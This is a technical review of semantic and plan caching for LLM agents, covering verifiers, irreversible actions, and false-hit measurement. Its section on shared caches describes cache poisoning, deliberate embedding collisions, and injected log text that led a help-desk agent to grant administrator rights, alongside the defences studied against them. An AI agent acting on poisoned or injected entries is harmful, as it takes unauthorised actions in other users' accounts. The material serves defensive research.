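A similarity threshold is applied to a score that usually comes from the two requests alone. A second model, the verifier, can also check whether the stored plan or answer fits the new request. Running the verifier on every entry in a large cache would take too long, so an embedding search usually finds the most similar stored request first, and the verifier then accepts or rejects its plan. If the verifier rejects the plan, the agent makes a new one. The reranker in Merchant and colleagues' equipment cache is a verifier of this kind.

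Xin and Abouelseoud also use two similarity thresholds so that their response cache calls the verifier less often. If the similarity is at least 0.97, the cache returns the stored answer unchecked. If it is below a lower threshold, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95, the cache treats the request as a miss. It sends only matches between the two thresholds, the "gray zone", to the verifier.

### A perfect verifier and a real one

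Xin and Abouelseoud replayed about 210,000 requests, made up of 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. With a loose threshold of 0.80 and no verifier, the cache gave wrong answers to 11.4% of the chatbot prompts and 34.3% of the searches. On the searches, that was two hits in five. (Noisy benchmark labels exaggerate these rates but barely affect the comparisons below.)

To estimate the most a verifier could help, researchers simulated one that is always right. With it, the cache served up to 20.6 more of every 100 chatbot prompts, and up to 27.9 more of every 100 searches, than with a plain threshold that had the same error rate.

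The next test used a real verifier, a small cross-encoder that read the new request and the stored answer together and produced a single score. Reading both texts together lets a cross-encoder compare them word by word, which an embedding model can't do because it processes each text separately.

| Change in hit rate at the same error rate, in percentage points | Chatbot prompts | Web searches | Questions from Quora |
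|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | up to +20.6 | up to +27.9 | up to +11.3 |
| Off-the-shelf cross-encoder | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.0 |
| Cross-encoder trained on the same kind of requests | up to +6.9 | up to +2.3 | up to +0.9 |

The perfect verifier's figures cover all the requests and the other rows cover only some of them, so comparisons between rows are approximate, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this difference. On the web searches, the off-the-shelf cross-encoder was worse than having no verifier. Depending on the settings, 21% to 50% of the matches it approved were wrong, and 33% to 74% of those it rejected were right.

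Part of the reason may be that the model was trained to rank web passages by their relevance to a search query, and instructions for pausing a subscription are relevant to someone who wants to cancel one. Xin and Abouelseoud consider this training mismatch a plausible cause but did not isolate its effect.

A simulation that assumes a perfect verifier can make a design look much better than it would be in use. Before adding an off-the-shelf verifier to a plan cache, a developer should check that it works better than a stricter similarity threshold on the agent's own requests.

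### Training the verifier on the cache's own requests

The same cross-encoder improved after Xin and Abouelseoud trained it on gray-zone matches labeled by whether reuse was right. On later requests, its score for ranking right matches above wrong ones rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for chatbot prompts and from 0.60 to 0.71 for searches, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It then beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings they tested. Using larger off-the-shelf models made almost no difference.

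Training needs a fair amount of data. On the searches, 500 examples or fewer made the verifier worse, and 1,000 were just enough to help. At the 50 requests a day that Basu assumes for one user, collecting 1,000 gray-zone examples would take between five and eleven weeks if the gray zone were as busy as in these tests. The labels do not have to be perfect, since training still helped with up to about 30% of them flipped at random. But even clean labels did not prevent the harm that drift caused on one company's customer-support traffic. (Xin sells a verification service based on these methods, although much of the study is unfavourable to off-the-shelf verifiers.)

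Xin and Abouelseoud also tested a simple rule that rejects a match if the two requests have different main verbs, which would separate "pause" from "cancel". On the chatbot prompts, the cross-encoder scored 0.77 at ranking the remaining matches, down from 0.86 on the full set, and they conclude that the idea fails. That may be too harsh, because removing the easy wrong matches leaves a harder set, and a lower score on it doesn't show that the rule and the verifier together make more errors. The rule isn't enough by itself, though, since "convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio" have the same verb.

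In another experiment, when the verifier rejected an answer, a language model rewrote it to fit the new request, much as a small planner does with a template. A judge marked 22% to 61% of the rewritten answers as wrong, depending on the dataset. Some of those were probably fine, because the judge compared them with a separately written answer and was strict about details. Still, after a rejection, it seems safer to make a new plan than to have a model adapt the rejected one.

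### Spending a limited number of checks

Pan and colleagues limit how often their response cache, SafeCache, may call its verifier. The stored answer still works in 1,667 of their 3,225 test pairs. In the other 1,558, it is wrong because of a change in the dialogue, the state of a tool, the date, the user's authorisation, the meaning of the request, or whether the assistant should refuse. Nearly half the pairs come from a collection of dialogues with virtual assistants, and 624 come from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

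SafeCache handles a request as follows:

1. It finds the most similar stored request.
2. Fixed rules list the conditions that the stored answer depends on, such as the user being authorised, and the matching facts in the new request and its context.
3. It computes how poorly the facts support the conditions. If *mᵢ* is the similarity between condition *i* and the closest fact, and there are *M* conditions, the mismatch is (1/*M*) Σ (1 − *mᵢ*).
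4. Other rules look for outright contradictions, such as a withdrawn authorisation, because an average could hide one bad mismatch among many good matches.
5. If the requests are very similar, the mismatch is low, the matches are clear and there is no contradiction, it reuses the answer. It sends less certain cases to the verifier and generates a new answer for the rest.

The developer sets a cap on the share of requests that can go to the verifier and a target for the false-hit rate. SafeCache then uses labelled data to pick the settings that give the most correct hits within both limits. Once the verifier calls run out, SafeCache generates new answers for uncertain cases instead of reusing cached ones unchecked.

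| Method | Correct hits, as a share of all requests | False-hit rate | Estimated time (no cache = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCache, up to 16% of requests verified | 36.4% | 0.18% | 0.65 |
| SafeCache, up to 30% verified | 40.2% | 0.37% | 0.61 |
| SafeCache, up to 30% verified, looser error target | 40.9% | 0.42% | 0.61 |
| Similarity above 0.80 (GPTCache) | 41.9% | 15.8% | 0.50 |
| Similarity above 0.99 (vCache with a fixed threshold) | 38.5% | 0.82% | 0.61 |
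| Similarity above 0.85, then a model compares the two requests (Cache-Me) | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.58 |
| Similarity of requests and of conversations (ContextCache) | 42.8% | 18.5% | 0.47 |

Only about half the pairs were safe to reuse, so a perfect cache would get hits on about half, and 40.9% is roughly four-fifths of that. Cache-Me found as many correct hits, but 9.0% of its hits were false. Its model reads the two requests without their context, so it can't detect a change that appears only in the context.

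A plain threshold of 0.99 did almost as well as SafeCache, without a verifier. It produced as many correct hits at 0.99 as at 0.98, which suggests that most of the reusable pairs had nearly identical wording. Few unsafe pairs can have been that similar, since only 44 of the 5,279 hits at 0.99 were false. A threshold would probably do worse on traffic where people reword their requests, or where identically worded requests often need different answers, but this test doesn't show by how much SafeCache would beat it.

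With the 16% cap, the verifier (DeepSeek V4 Pro) judged 1,911 matches and caught 41 of the 50 unsafe ones. The nine it missed were the only false hits at this setting, and all nine involved a change in the dialogue. Its overall accuracy of 97.3% is a less useful measure, because accepting every match would have scored 97.4%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, did about as well in the same role.

The verifier still allowed more correct reuse. When Pan and colleagues instead generated new answers for all the matches it would have checked, false hits fell to zero, but correct hits fell by 13 percentage points. However, SafeCache does not guarantee that it will meet its error target. With the target set to zero and the 16% cap, false hits occurred in 9 of 20 test runs.

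### Checking after the agent has responded

A verifier on the serving path makes the user wait. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, which avoids this delay by checking in the background. Krites works with one cache of curated answers that a larger model or human reviewers prepared in advance, and another that fills with new answers as requests arrive.

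If no curated request is similar enough to the new one, Krites answers from the second cache or from the language model. A judge then reads the new request along with the closest curated request and its answer. If the judge approves, Krites stores the curated answer under the new wording for later requests.

In simulations, the share of requests that got a curated answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. The simulations assumed a judge that never errs, and Xin and Abouelseoud's results show how much this assumption can overstate a design's performance. Singh and colleagues also tested a real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed with people on 99 of 100 pairs. This is encouraging, but they do not report how many of the 100 pairs were acceptable, so the score could be as uninformative as SafeCache's 97.3%.

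Krites also needs many judge calls. The simulations set the lower similarity limit to zero, so about 92 of every 100 chatbot prompts would have gone to the judge, including duplicates. With Krites, about 11 more of every 100 prompts got a curated answer. The total number of cache hits stayed the same, so Krites improved answers without reducing calls to the main model. Raising the lower limit would reduce both judge calls and curated answers.

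Singh and colleagues put the extra error at εp or less, where ε is the share of pairs the judge wrongly approves and *p* is the share of requests that get an approved answer. With ε at 1% and *p* at 11%, that is about 0.1% of requests. However, a single wrong approval for a very popular request could push the error higher.

In Krites, the judge checks each match after the first request but before anyone reuses the answer. A plan cache could do the same by planning the first request afresh and approving a stored plan for later ones. But the approval would not account for later changes to the facts or permissions. It would also cover only one wording, yet the cache would match other, similar requests to that wording without a check.

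### Correcting the agent while it acts

In *AgenticCache* (accepted at the MLSys 2026 conference), the background review can also change what the agent is doing. The embodied agents move around and handle objects in simulations, and their next step is often predictable. For example, after an agent went to grasp an object, it put the object into a container 59.7% of the time.

The cache stores pairs of consecutive steps. To choose the next step, the agent scores each candidate by multiplying how often it has followed the current step by how often the language model confirmed it when it was a candidate. The agent carries out the step with the highest score. Meanwhile, the language model makes its own choice, which often arrives several steps later. If the two choices match, the cache raises that step's score. If not, the cache lowers the score of the step the agent took, and the agent switches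 to the model's choice if it still can.

*AgenticCache* reports tests on four tasks (transport, cooking, puzzles and household work) with three sizes of GPT-5. Its agents had a success rate that was on average 22 percentage points higher than that of agents that wait for the model at every step, and they took 65% less time and used 50% fewer tokens.

About two-thirds of the improvement in success came from the puzzles with the two smaller models, where success rates rose from 0% and 22% to 100% on just nine episodes. The cache had started with steps from successful runs of the full GPT-5, so the smaller models were partly reusing its plans. With the full GPT-5 as the planner, success changed little, from 90% to 89% on transport and from 94% to 100% on cooking. When the cache started empty on long transport tasks, success rose from 43% to 63% with the smallest model and fell from 82% to 81%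 with the largest.

On the transport task, the success rate was 24% with a cache that never changed. Updating the cache added 12 percentage points, and letting the model interrupt a wrong step added another 35.

In another measurement, the agent's actions matched what GPT-5 would have chosen only about three-quarters of the time, yet the agent succeeded on 93% of tasks because most of the wrong steps only wasted time. Late corrections caused more trouble when several agents shared equipment, since two of them could claim the same cutting board and block each other for a while.

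### Why some actions cannot wait for a late check

After a wrong answer, the system can send a correction and delete the stored entry, although the user may already have acted on the answer. After a wrong payment or email, deleting the entry protects later users but does not undo the action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible if the software can restore the earlier state on its own from a recent copy. This includes a database change that the software can roll back, but not an email or a file deleted from someone else's server. *Speculative Actions* (2025) describes agents that act on a guess while a slower model decides, and limits these early actions to ones the agent can reverse or repair, for example with a refund.

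Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SPECMEM* that high similarity is no substitute for this rule. Their system retrieves a user's similar past tool call as a draft while the main model works out the correct call. An agent could save time by running the draft immediately. They simulated this for streams of 400 calls, with 14 tools whose effects cannot be undone.

| When the agent runs a draft early | Wrong irreversible actions per stream | Harmless early runs per stream |
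|---|---|---|
| Always | 124 | 255 |
| For irreversible tools, only above a confidence threshold of 0.7 | 40 | 244 |
| Never for irreversible tools | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, so the more informative result is that 41 correct drafts had to wait. A stricter similarity threshold would not have been a safe alternative, because some wrong drafts on replayed benchmark requests had a similarity of 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 let through between 33% and 60% of the wrong ones. So a plan cache that uses Xin and Abouelseoud's rule of skipping the verifier above 0.97 should still verify plans with irreversible steps.

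*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) allows a step to run early if it only reads data, if the corrected run would overwrite its effect, or if the software can hold the effect back, as with a draft email. Song and colleagues object to using repeatability as a test of safety, because deleting the wrong file is a loss even though deleting it twice has the same result as deleting it once. Fareed's overwriting condition is narrower but has a similar weakness. If a stored plan updates the wrong customer's record, a corrected run updates the right record but leaves the wrong one changed.

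An agent could run a stored plan's searches while the verifier checks the plan, provided it checks again before any irreversible step. Verification would then add little or no delay. The agent would also have to confirm that the early results still apply before using them. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system for running agents' steps early, requires that the main agent has now chosen the same action, the data that action read is still current, the output has the expected form, and the effects still apply. Neither study tested this arrangement on a plan cache.

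### What a plan verifier has to read

A verifier can only catch a mistake if the evidence for it is in front of it.

| What the verifier reads | A mistake it could then catch |
|---|---|
| Both requests | The plan for pausing a subscription, reused for a request to cancel it |
| The plan's steps | An export of "active users" with no step for the 30-day limit |
| The values filled in | An email to the wrong Alice, or an end date of 31 March where the query needs 1 April |
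| The current rules, permissions and data | An $80 refund without approval after the limit fell to $50 |

SafeCache's verifier receives both requests, both contexts and the stored answer. It returns "valid", "invalid" or "uncertain", and only "valid" allows reuse. Pan and colleagues supplied the context as text in their test. A working agent would first have to look up the current refund limit or the user's permissions, which would add work to the check.

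Some of the checking can be routine. In *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model checked new plans before execution for nonexistent tools, values of the wrong type, unmet preconditions and references to missing results. With GPT-5.4 on a test of multi-step tool use, every call could execute in 47% of runs when the agent followed unchecked plans and in 94% when it followed checked ones. But the agent with unchecked plans already completed 94% of the tasks, often recovering from failed calls, and no other version did better.

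A false hit can pass all of these checks, because a plan for cancelling a subscription runs perfectly even when the user wanted something else. The verifier also has to check whether the plan would do what the user wants. *VReAct* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether the steps, if each one succeeded, would answer the request. To save money, it first runs up to eleven checks in ordinary code, such as whether each tool exists, and calls the judge only when those are inconclusive.

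Software can check each step without a model when it can compute the right result. For stored solutions to simple equations, *StepCache* (2026) describes a rule that solves the new equation and flags any stored step that contradicts the solution. The system then repairs only those steps. Few requests to an agent have answers this easy to compute.

### When checking costs more than it saves

On average, checking stored plans saves money only if the share of plans the verifier accepts is greater than the cost of a check divided by the saving from each reuse. Pan and colleagues estimate that a check costs about 6% as much as generating a new answer, so more than about 6% of checks have to end in reuse. SafeCache's verifier accepted about 96% of the plans it read.

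In Xin and Abouelseoud's data from Amazon's customer support, only 1% to 1.5% of gray-zone matches were reusable, so at Pan and colleagues' price, even a perfect verifier would have cost more than it saved. A small cross-encoder might still save more than it costs, because it runs on an ordinary processor in about 33 milliseconds.

A plan verifier may need a larger model and a longer prompt that includes the steps, the tools and the current state. If a check cost two cents and each reuse saved six, at least a third of the plans would have to pass for checking to break even. Waiting time is less of a problem, since a check of a few seconds is short compared with the 25 seconds GPT-4 took to plan the ticket booking.

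A verifier can also be worth running because it prevents damage, but it may not prevent enough. Suppose 5% of the plans it checks are wrong, and it catches them at the same rate as SafeCache's verifier, which caught 41 of 50 unsafe matches. About 1% of the hits would still be false. That is about ten times the limit of one in a thousand for the ticket bookings, so the agent would do better to plan each booking from scratch.

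## Shared caches and requests made to look alike on purpose

When several people share a cache, one of them can cause a wrong match on purpose, unlike the accidental matches described so far.

If a company's agent keeps one plan cache for all its customers and stores a plan after each miss, any customer can add to the cache. When one customer's entry matches another's request, the agent runs the first customer's plan in the second customer's account, with the second customer's permissions. A customer who can cause such a match has some control over what the agent does for other people.

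### Keys that group similar texts

A cryptographic hash turns a text of any length into a short string, and similar texts get unrelated strings. Changing one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with 50% probability, and finding two texts with the same string should be practically impossible. If a cache used such a hash as its key, "check email" would match only an identical request, and adding a full stop would cause a miss.

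Embeddings work the opposite way and give similar texts similar vectors, so that "anything new in my inbox?" can match "check email". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, call these keys "fuzzy hashes". They argue that the property that produces hits also makes collisions easy to find, a collision being a match between texts that mean different things. (They also derive a lower bound on false hits, which the next section covers.)

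A cache that matches keywords exactly can still reuse the wrong plan, because the model that generates the keywords can give two different requests the same keyword. The studies below tested attacks on caches that compare embeddings, so it is unknown how well a keyword cache would resist them.

### How often deliberate matches succeed

In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries in response caches so that people who later asked an ordinary question got an answer chosen by the attacker. This attack, called cache poisoning, required only a normal user's access. It worked in 88% of attempts on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 89% on Microsoft's Azure and 87% on Alibaba Cloud. The team ran the cloud tests on its own installations, so they affected no real customers.

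A poisoned entry also matched 70% to 96% of rewordings of the question it targeted. Raising the similarity threshold made little difference up to 0.95. Above that, the attack's success rate dropped sharply, but a threshold that strict also makes the cache much less useful. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared.

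Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested deliberate collisions and got similar results, with hit rates of 83% to 87% on GPTCache and 78% to 88% on AWS and Azure. They also attacked an agent whose cache stored tool calls with their results. Without an attack, the agent chose the right tool 93.2% of the time and gave the right answer 87.0% of the time. Under attack, these figures fell to 8.7% and 3.2%. (The paper's formula defines the 8.7% as the share of runs that used the attacker's tool, but that would not fit the 90.6% hit rate.)

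In a single demonstration with a financial agent, the planted entry contained an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the agent reused the entry and placed the order in that user's account.

### Looking for extra text in the stored request

The most broadly tested defence comes from *Similarity Is Not Validity*, published in September 2026 by Zhang, Yao and colleagues. They noticed that in each poisoned entry they studied, the stored request contained text that the later user's request did not, and this extra text had shaped the stored answer.

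Their defence looks for such text in four steps:

1. When the cache stores an entry, the software makes shortened versions of the request by deleting parts of it, and embeds each one.
2. When a new request matches the entry, the software finds the shortened version most similar to the new request. It then computes how much the deletion raised the similarity.
3. If the rise exceeds a set limit, the software checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. One sign is that the answer repeats deleted words that the new request does not contain.
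4. If both checks raise suspicion, the cache rejects the hit and the language model answers afresh.

The rise in step 2, called the Deletion Gain, is

DG = max cos(E(*s*), E(*q*)) − cos(E(*k*), E(*q*)),

where *k*, *q* and E are the stored request, the new request and the embedding, as before, and *s* runs over the shortened versions.

For example, suppose the cache holds an answer to "export users active in the last 30 days", and someone asks to "export active users" without trying to cause a false match. Deleting "in the last 30 days" would probably bring the stored request closer to the new one. If the stored answer also mentions the 30 days, the cache rejects the hit.

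The answer check prevents many needless rejections. In one of the paper's examples, deleting "Please tell me" from a stored question about the longest English word raised the similarity from 0.94 to 0.99. Those words had no effect on the answer, so the cache could still reuse it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested about 2,400 poisoned entries of three kinds, with the defence's limits set to reject about 5% of valid hits. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 30.0% to 0.6% for the first kind, from 80.2% to 2.6% for the second and from 91.6% to 1.4% for the third. Even when attackers knew the exact wording of the later request and targeted the defence itself, it cut their success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%.

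Ordinary reuse fell by a fairly small amount. In a replay through GPTCache, the share of requests served from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%, and the share that got a poisoned answer fell from 0.4% to zero. The cache rejected more valid hits, between 5.7% and 12.9%, when the stored request included a harmless instruction such as "Please answer this question".

### Whether the same check catches accidents

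The defence is much less effective against accidental false hits. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also tested it on three sets of prompts with no attacks, at a similarity threshold of 0.90. They report how many hits it rejected and how many of those were valid, so the share of wrong hits it caught can be calculated.

| Prompts | Share of hits that were wrong | Valid hits rejected | Wrong hits rejected (calculated) |
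|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 84.2% | 5.3% | 35% |
| Web searches | 85.8% | 5.0% | 3% |
| Classification | 46.7% | 5.9% | 9% |

On web searches, the defence rejected wrong hits slightly less often than valid ones. On chatbot prompts, it removed about a third of the wrong hits, but about 78% of the remaining hits were wrong. A threshold of 0.90 was far too loose for this embedding model, and the defence could not make up for that.

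One likely reason is that the software deletes text only from the stored request. If the cache holds "export active users" and the new request adds the 30-day limit, the stored request has no extra text to delete, so the cache will probably serve the wrong answer.

### Comparing the answers instead of the requests

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, describe another check at lookup. A small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins in a similar way. They reason that an attacker can choose the stored request freely but has much less control over how the model answers it.

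In their main tests, the check cut the share of poisoned entries that produced a hit from 79–95% to at most 4%. It also lowered the hit rate on ordinary rewordings from 95–100% to 85–93%. Writing the 20 tokens also takes computing power, and Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache keeps 73–97% of its usual savings.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues got much weaker results from LaCache when they compared several defences, each set to reject about 5% of valid hits. Another defence they tested, key salting, adds the same secret text to every request before embedding it, so an attacker cannot easily predict which requests will match.

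| Defence | Blocked: wrong answers in natural wording | Blocked: attacks like Wu and colleagues' | Blocked: attacks like Zhang, Liu and colleagues' | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
| Key salting | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model compares the requests | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
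| Deletion Gain and answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 to 0.12 ms |

The attacks in the first two columns planted short wrong facts, such as a wrong name in an otherwise normal sentence. The right and wrong answers therefore begin almost identically, which may explain why LaCache did so much worse here than in its own tests. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested answers that start correctly and go wrong later, and 17% of those attacks succeeded.

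LaCache might catch some accidental false hits, since instructions for pausing a subscription would probably begin differently from instructions for cancelling one. But its ordinary test requests were all rewordings, so the study does not show how many it would catch. Key salting should have little effect on accidental false hits, because "check email" and "send email" remain similar when both begin with the same secret text.

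Wu and colleagues proposed a check that needs less computation and measures how surprising the stored answer is as a reply to the new request. Its average F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 for filters that looked only at the request. They warn that it works less well on open questions, such as which virtual-reality headset is best, because a planted answer can sound natural. In tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, a version of this check blocked only 41% to 55% of poisoned entries.

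### Checking entries before the cache can serve them

A cache can also screen entries before storing them. The user still gets an answer if the cache rejects an entry, so a wrong rejection only causes a later cache miss.

The simplest screen refuses requests with unnatural wording. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest one but do not report how many attacks it would stop or how much reuse it would prevent. Wu and colleagues found that only 22% of the requests such a filter flagged were malicious. This kind of screen would not reduce accidental false hits, since those come from normally worded requests. It can also miss influences that do not appear in the text. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes caches of a model's internal state, where harmless-looking text can carry the influence of reasoning that the system has discarded.

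*Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems* (Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby, 2026) describes a different approach, SAFE-CACHE. It holds new entries until a scheduled update, when it groups questions and answers that seem to share an intent and splits groups that appear to mix intents. It then compares new requests with the average of each group, so a single odd entry has less influence.

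Researchers added 900 altered entries to 1,800 ordinary ones and measured what share of the altered entries ended up in an ordinary group. The share was 52.77% for a GPTCache-style baseline and 14.27% for SAFE-CACHE. It was 32.66% when entries were grouped by questions alone, so including the answers more than halved the errors.

This result is also relevant to accidental matches, because many of the altered questions look like ones people ask anyway. For example, a question about where the Super Bowl is held in 2022 becomes one about 2023, and a question about New Zealand's population becomes one about Australia's. It is less clear how much reuse is lost. Afiffy and colleagues report a "cache precision" of 78%, but this figure fell as they raised the threshold, as a hit rate normally does. Requests that recur before the next update are also misses.

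The strictest rule lets ordinary requests use stored plans but never add any. Bindschaedler suggested a similar rule to keep misread questions out of a cache, and this one would also stop customers from planting entries. The company would have to write or approve every plan, and the agent would have to make a new plan for any task the company had not covered. Approved plans could still match the wrong requests.

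### Separate caches for users or permission levels

If each user has a separate cache, one user's entry can never serve another's request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend separate caches as the direct fix but did not measure how much reuse would be lost. Wu and colleagues argue that separate caches defeat the purpose of a response cache, because one person rarely asks similar questions twice.

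That objection may be weaker for plans, since people often give an agent the same chores repeatedly. Suppose 100 customers each ask for the same kind of task five times. With a shared cache, the agent makes one plan and reuses it for the other 499 requests. With separate caches, it makes 100 plans and reuses them for 400 requests, so the hit rate is still 80%. At seven cents a plan, the 99 extra plans cost about $7. But if each customer asks only once, separate caches serve none of the 100 requests, while a shared cache serves 99.

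A separate cache for each team or permission level preserves more reuse, but members of the same group can still plant entries for one another.

Separating caches also prevents some accidental wrong matches. A new employee could not get the plan stored for a payroll manager, and a team that means net revenue would not get another team's plan for gross revenue. Smaller caches also hold fewer entries that could match wrongly. But a user's request to check email can still match that user's own plan for sending it.

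### Recording where an entry came from

Harmful text can also reach a private cache through something the agent reads. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that finds a log entry from an outside address, claiming that a user named Bob is a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights, records this in its memory, and trusts the record in a later session.

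To guard against this, each stored plan could carry a record of who made the request and which outside sources the agent read while planning. The agent could then refuse to reuse a plan for a payment if a stranger's email had influenced it. If an account turned out to be malicious, the company could delete everything that account had added. The records take little space, but stricter rules would reduce reuse more. They don't prevent accidental false hits, though they make a bad plan easier to trace. They are also a limited defence, because one attacker can use several accounts. None of these studies measured how well such records work.

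### What has been tested on plans

None of these studies tested a defence on stored plans, and none measured separate caches, records of origin or a ban on adding plans in any setting. The attack closest to one on a stored plan was in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' work on tool calls and the share order. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that a poisoned template in a shared memory can affect every agent that uses it, but does not measure this risk.

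The defences would need changes before they could protect plan templates. The answer check in *Similarity Is Not Validity* looks for words from the stored request in the stored answer, but a template has had its names and numbers removed, so some of those words would be missing. The software would have to run this part of the check on the full plan before turning it into a template. It would also need the full original request, which a cache that keeps only a keyword or a shortened request would not have.

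LaCache's method may not distinguish between requests whose plans start with the same step. For example, plans for pausing and cancelling a subscription might both begin by finding the customer's account. To tell them apart, the agent would have to plan as far as the step that changes the subscription, and by then it would have done much of the work the cache was supposed to save.

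## How wrong reuse is measured, and what the measurements miss

Developers usually report a cache's hit rate first because it shows how much work the cache saves, but it doesn't show whether the reused items were right. *CacheSpec* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the response cache GPTCache on four sets of requests.

| Requests | Hit rate | Share of hits that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping requests | 91.8% | 0.02% |
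| Shopping requests, reworded | 89.2% | 7.1% |
| Questions about financial tables and text | 83.0% | 35.7% |
| Questions that apply a financial formula | 63.5% | 93.7% |

The cache had the most hits on the shopping requests, but nearly all of those hits were wrong because the requests named different products. Old answers were usually right for the formula questions because many of these were rewordings that kept the original answer.

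A low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents will fail at their tasks either. *AgenticCache* had its lowest hit rates, 39% to 46%, on cooking tasks, yet its agents completed all of those tasks when GPT-5 was the planner.

### A lower bound on false hits

A hit rate becomes more useful when a developer also knows how many requests the cache could have served correctly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who studied deliberate collisions, prove a simple bound. Let *h* be the hit rate, and let *r* be the share of all requests for which the stored item that the cache finds would be right. Then

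false-hit rate ≥ 1 − *r*/*h*.

Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are reusable and the cache serves 30. At most 10 of those 30 hits can be right, so at least 20, or two-thirds, are wrong.

A request counts toward *r* only if the plan that the cache would return is suitable. If the right plan is in the cache but the search finds an unsuitable one, the request doesn't count. A developer who knows only how many requests have a suitable plan somewhere in the cache can use that number instead. It is at least as large as *r*, so the bound still holds but is weaker.

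The bound gives only the minimum amount of wrong reuse, which is often zero. If 30% of requests are reusable and the cache serves 10%, anywhere from none to all of its hits could be wrong.

The share of cache hits that are wrong is most informative when few near matches are reusable. Xin and Abouelseoud examined customer-support messages to the telecoms company Comcast whose similarity to an earlier message was between 0.80 and 0.97. Only 1.0% of these near matches were reusable in the earlier part of the data, and 5.2% in the later part. A cache that served half of the later near matches would be wrong on at least nine hits in ten. These percentages are rough, because the labels depend on whether the company had sent nearly the same reply to both customers.

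### Two measurements of GenCache

GenCache stores programs. It groups similar prompts together with a language model's responses to them. Once a group has four examples, a model writes a program that uses a text pattern to find the words that vary between prompts and inserts them into a new response. For "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon", the program picks out the item and writes the steps to search for it.

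*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues) reports that about 2% of GenCache's hits were wrong when only the values changed, and 7.84% when the wording changed too. One pattern took whatever followed "need" as the product, so when a user wanted a wireless headphone and added "need it in black", the program returned "it in black" as the item to buy.

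CacheSpec also stores programs, but a small language model reads each new request and fills in the values, so the wording does not have to match a pattern. If a value is missing or has the wrong type, the large model handles the request.

Chen, Feng and colleagues rebuilt GenCache and ran it on 10,136 shopping requests, four times in each of two set-ups. When the large model worked alone, between 78% and 83% of cache hits were right. When a small model drafted the large model's text to save time (speculative decoding), between 43% and 71% were right.

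These results are far worse than the original ones, but the two studies used different models and scored the hits differently. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe their version of GenCache as faithful, though they were testing it against their own system. The comparison therefore doesn't show which figure a new user should expect.

The variation between runs matters more. Speculative decoding should change the output little, because the large model checks each draft. The variation probably arises because a single badly written program can serve thousands of requests and change the whole result. Anyone testing such a cache should build it from scratch several times.

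### Test requests that are too easy

Some tests contain few requests for which reuse would be wrong. In AgentReuse's main test, about 98% of requests could reuse a plan, so a cache that always reused one could have had a false-hit rate of only about 2%.

The reworded shopping requests have a similar weakness. The test kept only rewordings that a model judged equivalent to the original. CacheSpec served 98% of them from its cache and got about 97% of those hits right. This shows that it handles rewording well, but not whether it would avoid reusing a cached plan when a similar-looking request needs a different action.

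At the other extreme, reuse would be wrong for nearly half of SafeCache's 3,225 test pairs, which may be more than in ordinary traffic. A study can make its results easier to apply elsewhere by reporting two rates: *a*, how often the cache reuses an item that fits, and *b*, how often it reuses one that does not. A developer can then estimate the false-hit rate for any mix of requests:

false-hit rate = (1 − *r*)*b* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

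Suppose a cache returns a stored plan for 95% of the requests that can reuse one (*a*) and for 5% of those that can't (*b*). If 98% of requests can reuse a plan, about 0.1% of hits are wrong. If only 30% can, about 11% of hits are wrong, although the cache is no worse. *b* may also change with the mix of requests, because some unsuitable requests are much harder to recognise than others.

### Labels and judges

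Many tests, including Basu's and the main one by Li and colleagues, compare the cache's choices with labels and never run the reused plan. This can miss errors when two requests share a class but need different tools, and it can overcount errors when the same plan would work for requests in different classes.

Checking the final result can also miss errors if the scoring is lenient. On the reworded shopping requests, more than 96% of CacheSpec's hits counted as correct. But when Chen, Feng and colleagues checked the values separately, the small model had extracted the exact maximum price only 40.8% of the time. An agent that buys things using the wrong maximum price could exceed the user's budget.

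Researchers often have a language model do the scoring. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers in their tests of Agentic Plan Caching, in which GPT-4o was also the large planner. This matters more when the judge has to decide whether a plan is right than when it only has to compare a number with a reference answer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that a judge may be unable to solve the task it is marking. It also reports errors in the reference answers of a planning benchmark, so marking against an answer key can also give wrong scores.

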